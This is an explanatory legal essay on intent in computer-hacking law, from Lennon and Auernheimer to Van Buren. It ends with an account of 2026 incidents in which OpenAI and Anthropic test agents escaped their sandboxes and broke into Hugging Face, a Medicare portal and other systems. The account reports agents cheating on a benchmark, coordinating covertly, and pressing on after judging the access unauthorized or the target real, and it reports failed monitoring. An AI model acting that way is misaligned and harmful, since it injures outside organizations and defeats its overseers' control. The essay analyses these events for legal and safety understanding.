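In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), two High Court judges disagreed with the lower court. They accepted that anyone who runs a mail server normally consents to receiving email, but held that this implied consent has limits. Mr Justice Jack compared the server's owner to a householder, who lets strangers walk up to the front door for a legitimate reason but does not consent to a burglar doing so, or to having the letter box stuffed with rubbish. He also refused to examine the emails one at a time, because Lennon had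 started all of them with a single act and purpose.

Jack then suggested a test that imagined Lennon asking the company for permission. The company would have wondered why he bothered to ask if he could email it about his dismissal, but it would have given a very different answer if he had asked to start Avalanche. The High Court sent the case back to the district judge, who still had to decide whether Lennon *knew* that he had no permission. Jack thought the test could help there too, by asking what answer Lennon would have expected.

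This test is a practical way to tell an accident from an exploit, because it depends on something a person can have in mind. The housing applicant who changed a number in a web address out of curiosity may never have thought about "authorization". But if asked, the applicant would surely guess that the housing office would not allow reading strangers' files. The test is less useful when the owner's view isn't obvious. Jack himself left open whether a computer's owner impliedly consents to an email sent under a false name as a joke.

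### Flaws that anyone could use

In both *Morris* and *Lennon*, the judges relied on the purpose of a system. American courts have been less willing to do so when the system simply allowed the access.

In April 2009 a gambler named John Kane pressed the cash-out button on a video-poker machine in Las Vegas, and the machine signaled a jackpot for a hand he had not just played. Kane told an attendant about the mistake, but the attendant thought he was joking and paid him anyway. Kane then called a friend, Andre Nestor, and the two spent hours working out how to repeat the error. They found a sequence of button presses that let them win a hand at a low stake, raise the stake afterwards and collect the jackpot again at the higher rate. They won hundreds of thousands of dollars at several casinos without tampering with any of the machines.

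Federal prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and with the CFAA's fraud offence. They argued that the players had permission to play video poker but not to produce payouts the casino never intended. According to Proskauer's *No Expansion of CFAA Liability for Monetary Exploit of Software Bug* (2013), a law firm's account of the case, a magistrate judge recommended dismissing the CFAA counts in October 2012. The magistrate did not think a stand-alone poker machine was a "protected computer". More importantly, gamblers agree to no terms of use and the software itself enforces the rules of the game, so the players had stayed within their access, however they used it.

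Kerr was unsure about this reasoning. In a 2012 post about the ruling on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he objected that if whatever the software allows is permitted, nobody can ever break the law. *Morris* also seemed to support the opposite result, since the players had hardly used the machine for its intended function. Kerr still tentatively thought the magistrate was right, because the players were after money, not data, and the prosecutors were treating the fraud itself as the unauthorized access, although the statute requires both.

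No higher court settled the matter. When the trial judge asked for further argument on the hacking counts, the prosecutors withdrew them, and they dropped the remaining charges in November 2013. *United States v. Kane* is therefore weak precedent, but it does show that a person can deliberately exploit a flaw and still not be guilty of hacking, because prosecutors must prove unauthorized access as well as intent.

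Andrew Auernheimer's case closely resembles the housing office example of a changed web address, but on a much larger scale. When the first iPad came out in 2010, the phone company AT&T tried to save its customers some typing by having its server fill in the owner's email address when an iPad sent its serial number to the login page. Daniel Spitler, who had bought an iPad SIM card but didn't own an iPad, noticed his own email address on the page. He changed one digit of the serial number in the web address, and somebody else's email address appeared.

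Spitler wrote a program to try one number after another, and Auernheimer, whom he knew only from chat rooms, helped him improve it. In four days they collected 114,000 email addresses. Auernheimer told journalists about the flaw and gave the list to a reporter at the news site Gawker, which published a story that included a few of the addresses in redacted form. A jury in New Jersey convicted Auernheimer of conspiracy to violate the CFAA and of identity fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

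The Third Circuit threw out the convictions in *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (2014), but only because the trial had taken place in the wrong state. Neither the two men nor AT&T's servers had been in New Jersey. In a footnote, the judges observed that New Jersey's own hacking law required the breach of a password or some other barrier in the code. They had seen no evidence that the program breached one. It had only collected information that AT&T "unintentionally published". The footnote did not affect the outcome and concerned state law, but it suggests how those judges might have approached the federal question.

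### What counts as closed

The Supreme Court first interpreted the CFAA's rules on access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, had searched a law-enforcement database for personal reasons, although his department had told him to use it only for work. The Court held 6–3 that this did not violate the CFAA. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from areas of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them. Van Buren was allowed to use the database, so his motive for searching it didn't matter.

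In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court described the test as whether the gates are "up or down" but did not fully explain what counts as a gate. Kerr (2021) points out in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* that the court suggests in one footnote that a gate is an authentication requirement, such as a password, but leaves open in another whether a contract or written policy could also close a gate. Kerr thinks the decision leaves lower courts to separate real barriers from "speed bumps", a distinction that depends on how people generally understand a restriction as well as how it works technically.

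A large data theft soon tested the rule. In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, was accused of scanning Amazon's cloud for customers with misconfigured firewalls. According to the indictment, she sent commands through those firewalls to obtain login credentials, then used them to copy data belonging to the bank Capital One and other companies. Her lawyers argued that the servers had automatically authorized her when they returned the credentials.

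In the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (2022), the judge disagreed, writing that only a computer's owner, or someone with similar authority, can authorize access, and that being technically able to get in is not authorization. He was less sure about the first step, getting into a server that its owner meant to be private but that requires no password, which he called a "gray area". He didn't have to resolve this, because using somebody else's credentials was enough for the charges to go to trial.

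A person can also lose permission they once had. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Computer Fraud Use of Protected Computer*, an employee acts without authorization by using a computer after the employer has withdrawn permission. In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Nosal*, a recruitment firm had cancelled the logins of David Nosal and two colleagues when they left. The colleagues kept searching the firm's database with the login of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there. The court held that this access was without authorization, even though the assistant's password was valid.

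Nosal's colleagues would find it much harder than Spitler to claim that they got in by accident. The kind of barrier therefore matters to proving intent as well as to authorization. Someone who had to get past a password usually knows that the owner wants to keep people out, while someone who followed a web address may not.

### Stumbling in and carrying on

In these cases, accident excuses access but seldom the damage that follows deliberate access. Sablan could not rely on accident because she had meant to log in. Someone who reached the same files through a wrong click would not have committed the offence, however much the bank had to pay for repairs.

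Several of the defendants began with an accident. Kane did not plan his first jackpot, and Spitler saw only his own email address until he changed a digit. A prosecutor would have had no case against either man at that stage. Within hours or days, each man knew how the flaw he had found worked and was using it repeatedly. The Senate committee that wrote "intentionally" into the law in 1986 expected an honest visitor to withdraw at once, and whether someone does so is the ordinary way to tell if a mistake has ended.

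Kane kept using the flaw once he understood it, yet the magistrate judge thought that he had stayed within his access. A prosecutor seeking a hacking conviction must show that the conduct was both intentional and unauthorized, and carrying on deliberately establishes only the intent.

### Why accidental cases rarely reach court

The simplest reason not to prosecute accidental access is that an element of the crime is missing. If the only evidence is that a person opened the wrong file and left, a prosecutor in the United States cannot prove that the access was intentional, and one in England cannot prove that the person knew it was unauthorized, so the investigation would normally end.

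Prosecutors must also prove beyond reasonable doubt what the person was thinking, which a server's log does not record. Someone who opened one page for ten seconds can offer many innocent explanations, and the prosecutor may be unable to disprove them even if the person was snooping.

Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. In the United States they weigh the sensitivity of the system, the harm to the victim and the value of deterring others. An accidental visit that exposed little and caused no loss scores low on all three. Prosecutors might never have charged Cuthbert if he had told the police the truth straight away, even though his conduct on New Year's Eve would have been the same.

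Kerr noted in his 2003 survey that defendants had disputed the mental state required by these statutes only in cases where the offence also involved damage. They admitted knowing that their access was unauthorized but denied intending the harm. Courts had therefore said very little about accidental access, though they had said a good deal about accidental damage. Lawyers can be fairly confident that an honest mistake is a defence, because the statutes and the Senate report both support this, but few decisions explain how large a mistake can be or how quickly a person must leave the system.

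### The Justice Department's charging policy

The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its manual last marked as updated in May 2022, directs federal prosecutors not to charge someone with access without authorization unless three conditions are met. The person must not have had permission under any circumstances from anyone entitled to give it. They must have known the facts that made the access unauthorized. And the prosecution must serve the department's aims of protecting privacy and security.

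The middle condition matters most for accidents. A prosecutor "must be prepared to prove" that the defendant was aware of those facts at the time of the conduct, so learning of them afterwards is not enough. As elsewhere in criminal law, the defendant need not have known that the conduct was illegal.

The rule for prosecuting people who already have some access, such as employees and registered users, is stricter. Code or configuration must divide the computer into separate areas, such as folders or user accounts. A contract or a website's terms of service is not usually enough. The department will not prosecute somebody for embellishing a dating profile or checking sports scores at work, but it may prosecute a person who has an account on a shared service and opens another user's account.

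The Department of Justice manual goes further than the courts have. *Van Buren* left open whether policies can make access unauthorized, and there is little in the older cases about how prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the relevant facts. But the department states that the manual creates no rights that a defendant could enforce, so a defendant could not have a case dismissed because the prosecutor ignored it, though the prosecutor might get into trouble with superiors. The manual also does not bind state prosecutors or companies that want to sue.

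According to the Department of Justice, the 2022 revision was also the first to direct that good-faith security research should not lead to charges. The definition covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. They must use what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or service safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research.

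Under this policy a federal prosecutor would probably not have prosecuted Cuthbert, although his main aim was to protect his own card details, which may not count as research. Thompson's case is easier. She compared herself to a "white hat" hacker, who finds flaws to get them fixed. According to Law Street Media's *Jury Finds Ex-Amazon Worker Guilty of Computer Access Crimes*, prosecutors replied that she never planned to tell Capital One, bragged to friends online and used the companies' servers to mine cryptocurrency. The jury convicted her of wire fraud and several hacking offences, and acquitted her on two other counts.

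### The evidence that people meant it

Few defendants admit they knew they were breaking in, so prosecutors have to infer it from behaviour. The manual lists three kinds of proof: technology meant to keep people out, even if it failed; messages telling the person they had no access; and the person's own words or actions.

| Evidence | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence after a refusal | Lennon changed the sender's address to get past attempts to block his emails | The person took the refusal for a technical fault |
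| Use of another person's credentials, or of expired ones | Sablan's old password; the login that Nosal's colleagues borrowed | The person thought the permission was still valid |
| Concealment | Morris released his worm from MIT to hide its link to Cornell; Thompson allegedly hid her location | Many people hide their location for privacy |
| A tool built for the purpose | Morris's password guesser; Spitler's program for trying serial numbers | The tool also has a legitimate use |
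| The person's own statements | Thompson compared her conduct with that of a hacker who had been arrested | Boasting or a joke |
| What the person did afterwards | Thompson mined cryptocurrency on the servers | The person meant to report the flaw but delayed |

Persistence after a clear refusal is probably the most convincing evidence of intent, because the person can no longer say they assumed the system was open. They have to explain why they thought the owner had since allowed access. A cease-and-desist letter has the same effect, provided the person received and understood it.

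The use of stolen credentials is nearly as strong evidence of intent. It is hard to type in someone else's password by accident, and a password requirement is a sign that the system's owner lets in only certain people.

Concealment is weaker evidence of intent than it looks. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* alleges that Thompson used a virtual private network and Tor, two services that disguise where a user is connecting from, but many people with nothing to hide use both. Cuthbert did not conceal anything on the night, and the story he later told the police may show only that he was frightened. Concealment is stronger evidence when it begins just before the access or takes some effort, as Morris's did.

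A defendant's own words can show whether access was accidental or deliberate. Thompson knew about Adrian Lamo, who had been convicted of getting into the *New York Times*' internal network through a badly configured server. She described her own activities as "way worse" than what Lamo was first arrested for. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington cited this as evidence that she understood the legal risk.

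### The same request from three senders

Suppose an electricity company's customers log in to a website to see their bills, and each bill has a number in its web address. The server checks that a visitor has logged in, but a programmer forgot to make it check whose bill the visitor is asking for. The server receives a request for bill 70318 from a customer whose own bill is 70381, and it sends back a stranger's name, address and bank details.

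The sender may be a confused customer who swapped two digits when copying the number from a letter. The customer sees the wrong name, closes the page and phones the company. They did not mean to open anyone else's bill and did not know that the number led to one, so they have not committed an offence of unauthorized access in the United States or in England.

Or the sender may be a security researcher who has noticed that the numbers run in sequence and wants to know whether the server checks them. The researcher opens bill 70318, sees that it belongs to someone else, and reports the flaw that night without keeping a copy. The access was deliberate, and the researcher at least suspected that the bill was private. If prosecutors could show that the researcher knew it was private, they would have most of what they need for a charge. US prosecutors should decline the case if the evidence shows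 good faith. An English judge who followed *Cuthbert* could convict, since a good motive would not be a defence. The researcher would have been safer with the company's permission or a test account it had set up.

The third possible sender is a thief who wants bank details to sell. After bill 70318 appears, the thief writes a program to download the next 20,000 bills and runs it through an anonymous connection. The thief intended the access and knew that the bills belonged to other people. The thief also acted for private gain, which raises the maximum sentence under the CFAA.

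The server's log has the same entry for bill 70318 in each case, so an investigator would learn more from what the person did next, whether that was a phone call, a report or a request for bill 70319. The confused customer can also lose the excuse by seeing the stranger's name and then opening the next bill out of curiosity, because the swapped digits explain only the first request.

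## What happened when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents run by two American developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), got into computers that belonged to other people. In the best-documented cases, most of the agents were being tested on their hacking skill when they left the test environment and reached real systems. The developers' own staff usually set the tasks and ran the agents, so the same company was developer, operator and user.

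Most of the evidence comes from the developers, who had to consider their reputations and possible lawsuits. But their reports include plenty that reflects badly on them, and some victims published their own accounts. The agents also left an unusual kind of record, because models like these write out their reasoning as they work. An investigator can read what an agent wrote just before it acted, though the text may not include everything that led to the action.

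### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of it.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent is given a piece of software with a real flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent shows it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had therefore asked the agents to hack, but only the test's own targets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

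The agents went to Hugging Face to look for answers. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But some had read in the published test materials that the scoring also checked whether an agent had used the intended flaw, so they kept looking for a full solution. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

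Some agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task. One called using a leaked credential there "arguably unauthorized" and then added "Yet goal solution." Another wrote that its instructions were to exploit the test target, not Hugging Face, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found in its own reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets. The datasets' names suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a related test. On four other online services, the agents also used four accounts whose credentials were exposed on the internet.

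OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on purpose. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that the models were less inclined than usual to refuse hacking requests. They also ran without the classifiers that screen for dangerous activity in OpenAI's public products. The company wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and it relied on the isolation of the test environment to keep them away from outside systems. Much of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest came from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

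### The warnings at OpenAI

In mid-May, agents in a training run began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, although OpenAI had not set them up to communicate. The notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet from environments where OpenAI did not allow internet access. The table lists the warnings that employees saw before the attack on Hugging Face, as OpenAI describes them.

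| Date | Warning | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and there were instances of forbidden internet access | An internal team | Agents were still using the message board in late June |
| 27 June | An alert about agents probing OpenAI's research network | On-call responders, who traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | The on-call staff advised that stopping the test run was not required |
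| 5 July | An alert after the shared service crashed, with evidence that someone had taken administrator control of it | Incident responders | They took the service offline, cancelled credentials and blocked the flaws they knew of; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling the July alert did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. Yet the on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

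These warnings concerned OpenAI's own network and its agents' use of the internet, and did not single out Hugging Face as a target. But agents in training runs had twice used strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, once to look for a file and once to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that the second episode was connected with the July attack. It is unclear whether anyone at the company noticed either episode at the time.

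### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had determined that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the intrusion, but did not know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its internal systems, where its agents had remained active after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned on 20 July that the credentials had already been cancelled, and realised that it was responsible for the attack. It told the public the next day.

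Early accounts disagree about how OpenAI discovered the agents' activity. OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had found it internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, relying on Reuters reporting, said that the company was unaware of it until Hugging Face published its notice. The later timeline partly supports both accounts. OpenAI's monitoring did detect the agents, but only inside OpenAI, and the company needed information from Hugging Face to connect them with the break-in, which had ended a week earlier.

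OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and began to rebuild the systems its agents had compromised. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour independently.

### How long the attack lasted

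Published figures for the length of the attack range from a weekend to about a week, mainly because they measure different things. Hugging Face said in its first notice that the intruder had moved through its systems "over a weekend". In its later timeline, it put the intrusion into its own infrastructure at roughly two and a half days. This fits OpenAI's dates of 11 to 13 July, a Saturday to a Monday.

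The same timeline also covers a longer period of about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. It starts earlier because it includes the agents' preparations on computers outside Hugging Face. The independent investigators looked at 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as part of the incident. ITPro's early report that an agent first got out between 11 and 13 July is outdated, since OpenAI now dates the internet access behind the attack to 8 July.

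The best estimate for the length of the intrusion into Hugging Face itself is therefore two and a half days. The agents' wider activity lasted longer and continued inside OpenAI's network until 19 July.

### The numbers in California's complaint

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a civil suit against OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026), the state alleges that about 1,200 agents took part in the message board and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly reported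 27 incidents.

No court has ruled on any of this. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research independently supports the first number. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) also reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, but that count doesn't show how many attacked anyone.

The state says the figure of more than 80 came from OpenAI, in its dealings with the attorney general's office. The figure counts losses of control, a broader category than break-ins that could include an agent that misbehaved only on OpenAI's own computers, so it does not establish that there were 80 outside victims. Sources also differ slightly on how many cases OpenAI had made public. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives 28.

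OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that all the leading AI developers had found the same problem and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI". According to the company, it had been open with Bonta's staff and took its models' misbehaviour seriously. California disputes the claim of transparency, complaining that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

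### Anthropic and three organizations

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had got into the real systems of outside organizations. Three organizations were affected, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model had been given a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into another machine on the network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had asked for an intrusion, but into a fictional organization. It told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were in fact connected to the internet, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. Anthropic's instructions also set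 no limits on where a model could look.

As at OpenAI, the tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public models. The models still had their ordinary safety training.

In four of the six runs, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack happened to share its name with a real website. The model had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In all four runs the model eventually wrote that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

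In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry where programmers download code, to trap a company from the fictional scenario. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained this company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, although it had not known the company existed when it published the package. Early in the run, it had written that publishing would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

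In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise and stopped on its own.

Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the internet connection until the review in July. The two organizations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either. But there were signs in the transcripts, which included reasoning by several of the models about whether their targets were real. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have read the transcripts more thoroughly, and that checking the connection beforehand or monitoring the tests live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

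The company acted quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found all three incidents by 24 July. It sent notices to Irregular and the three organizations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July, when it was still trying to reach one of the organizations.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' values, because the models had false information about where they were. This explanation fits the third incident fairly well, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that it was dealing with a real company. Anthropic itself thinks Mythos 5 went too far by publishing the package, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

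### The Medicare statistics portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government says the agent reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

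Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest chronology, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. The agent first tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, failed, and then turned to the Medicare site. The agent lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models.

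The chronology contains no warning about this agent at the time of the intrusion. About three weeks earlier, an OpenAI team had seen forbidden internet access in a training run. Nine days after the intrusion, on-call staff dealt with the alert of 27 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

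OpenAI waited almost another month to tell the victim. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The email called the incident a "security vulnerability" and said OpenAI's model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything, and offered to brief the agency's security staff.

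OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the intrusion. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a routine check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, so the agency was responsible for part of the delay.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed that the company had disclosed it so late. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

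### Other websites and US government agencies

In another incident, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received some 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted it had not disclosed the incident and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Nolan (2026) writes in *Fortune* that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

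Two days later, in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Nolan (2026) reported that the list was longer. The agents may have reached these websites without breaking into them, so this evidence alone does not establish at least 12 more intrusions. OpenAI has also described incidents in tests that outside laboratories ran on its models. As in Anthropic's case, a mistake in the test setup had left the models with internet access.

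Focal News reports that California's attorney general accuses OpenAI's agents of breaking into the systems of city, state and federal agencies, schools and small businesses. The reported accusation doesn't establish what each agent had been asked to do, which safeguards were missing, who saw any warnings or when OpenAI found out. Until those details are known, the American cases are much weaker evidence than the Medicare breach, which both OpenAI and the Australian government have acknowledged.

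### Police reports and criminal charges

No prosecutor is known to have brought criminal charges over any of these incidents by early December 2026, though at least one had been reported to law enforcement. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion, when it did not yet know who was behind it.

Five days later OpenAI said its models were behind the breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. On 3 August Schneier publicly asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and compared the attack to Morris's worm, which was also an experiment that escaped.

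Anthropic's report describes notices to the victims, to Irregular and to PyPI, but no referral to the police. In September, the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber security agency, was investigating the Medicare breach. The Australian government also set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and is preparing AI safety legislation for 2027. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and that investigation led to the civil suit.

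## The view that there is no crime without a person who meant it

Leonard Bailey used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, where he helped develop the policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that, under the current statute, he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" over the AI agents' break-ins. Bailey also doubts that amending the statute would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be "technology neutral", meaning they forbid the same conduct whatever tool a person uses.

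Many other lawyers agree that a charge would probably fail. Kiran Raj, another former senior Justice Department official, calls it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the intrusions (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). By early August, Mike Masnick was describing this in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) as the general consensus. The CFAA requires intentional access, and no human had decided to break in. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, likewise describes hacking law as assuming that a human intended the break-in.

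### Looking for the person who meant it

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, considers three situations, two of which depend on the user's instructions. If the user tells an agent to hack, the agent is a tool and the user has the intent. If the instruction is vague, a court would have to consider how foreseeable the intrusion was. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives an example from Australia, where a man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. His request was not a crime, but the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class.

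Prosecution is hardest when an agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated. The law firm imagines a security agent that leaves the environment it has permission to test and enters someone else's systems, which is close to what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic.

A 2025 legal article on Mondaq had reached a similar conclusion about a hypothetical hospital whose agent sent the government false bills. No human had "knowingly" committed fraud, and the staff were at worst negligent, which is not enough for a conviction. Prosecutors could not easily charge the hospital itself, because a company's guilt depends on what specific employees intended. Courts have generally held that the constitutional guarantee of due process forbids imprisoning people for someone else's act without proof of personal blame.

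OpenAI's agents wrote out their reasoning, including their doubts about authorization, so their "intent" was less opaque than these lawyers expected. Such a record would be damaging evidence against a human hacker. But a court cannot convict an agent, and Raj thinks its intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

A charge would also be hard to reconcile with the Department of Justice's policy on what a defendant must have known at the time, because OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until a week after the break-in ended.

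On this view, the difference in intent also answers Schneier's comparison with the Morris worm. Morris meant to get into strangers' computers and denied only that he intended the damage, while OpenAI tried but failed to restrict its agents to the test targets.

### Why the law asks for a guilty mind

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known modern defence of this requirement in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). He accepted that the general aim of punishment is to reduce crime, but argued that it is fair to punish only people who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. Under this rule, people can plan their lives, because they can avoid prison by choosing not to offend. If the state punished pure accidents, even careful people could not be sure of avoiding punishment.

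American judges reach a similar result when they interpret statutes. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morissette v. United States* (1952). In December 1948 Morissette, who collected scrap iron in winter, went hunting on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan. To pay for the trip, he took three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings and sold them for $84. He loaded them in broad daylight and told investigators everything, saying he had thought the casings were abandoned. The trial judge told the jury that this belief was no defence, since Morissette had meant to take them.

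The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that American courts had consistently held that "wrongdoing must be conscious to be criminal". He cited Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." Congress may abandon the requirement, but it has to do so clearly. Morissette meant to take the casings but was mistaken about whether anyone still wanted them. In a hacking case, the equivalent mistake would be about whether the access was authorized.

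In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same presumption to a dangerous object. Officers had found a rifle in Staples's home that somebody had modified to fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the rifle could fire automatically. A severe penalty suggests that Congress did not mean to drop the mental-state requirement, especially if people could otherwise be convicted for conduct they had every reason to think lawful.

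The closest parallel to hacking is *Ruan v. United States* (2022), a U.S. Supreme Court case about doctors who had prescribed controlled drugs. The statute makes it a crime to dispense such drugs "knowingly or intentionally", except as authorized. The Court held that "knowingly or intentionally" also applies to the lack of authorization. Once a doctor produces evidence of having been authorized, prosecutors must prove that the doctor knew or intended that the prescription was unauthorized. If courts read "intentionally" in the CFAA the same way, prosecutors would have to show that someone meant to access the computer and knew or intended that the access was unauthorized.

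These arguments support requiring some fault for a crime better than they support requiring intention. Hart thought the state could also fairly punish carelessness, if the person had the ability and a fair chance to take care. Jackson listed negligence crimes such as involuntary manslaughter among the exceptions to the rule about intent. He also described the "public welfare offenses" that legislatures created when factories, traffic and mass-produced food made it easier to hurt strangers. He mentioned an 1866 English case in which a court held a quarry owner liable because workmen had dumped refuse into a river, although the owner played no active part in managing the business and didn't know about the dumping.

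An AI developer is more like the quarry owner than like Morissette. But Jackson noted that the penalties for public-welfare offences are usually small and do little damage to a person's reputation. A hacking conviction can mean years in prison, and Congress wrote "intentionally" into the CFAA. The cases therefore strongly support Bailey's reading of the present statute, though Congress remains free to write a different statute.

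### Knowing in advance what is forbidden

Criminal law should also give people fair warning. Under the US Constitution, a criminal statute must be clear enough for ordinary people to tell what it forbids. When serious doubt remains about its meaning, courts are supposed to interpret it in favour of the accused.

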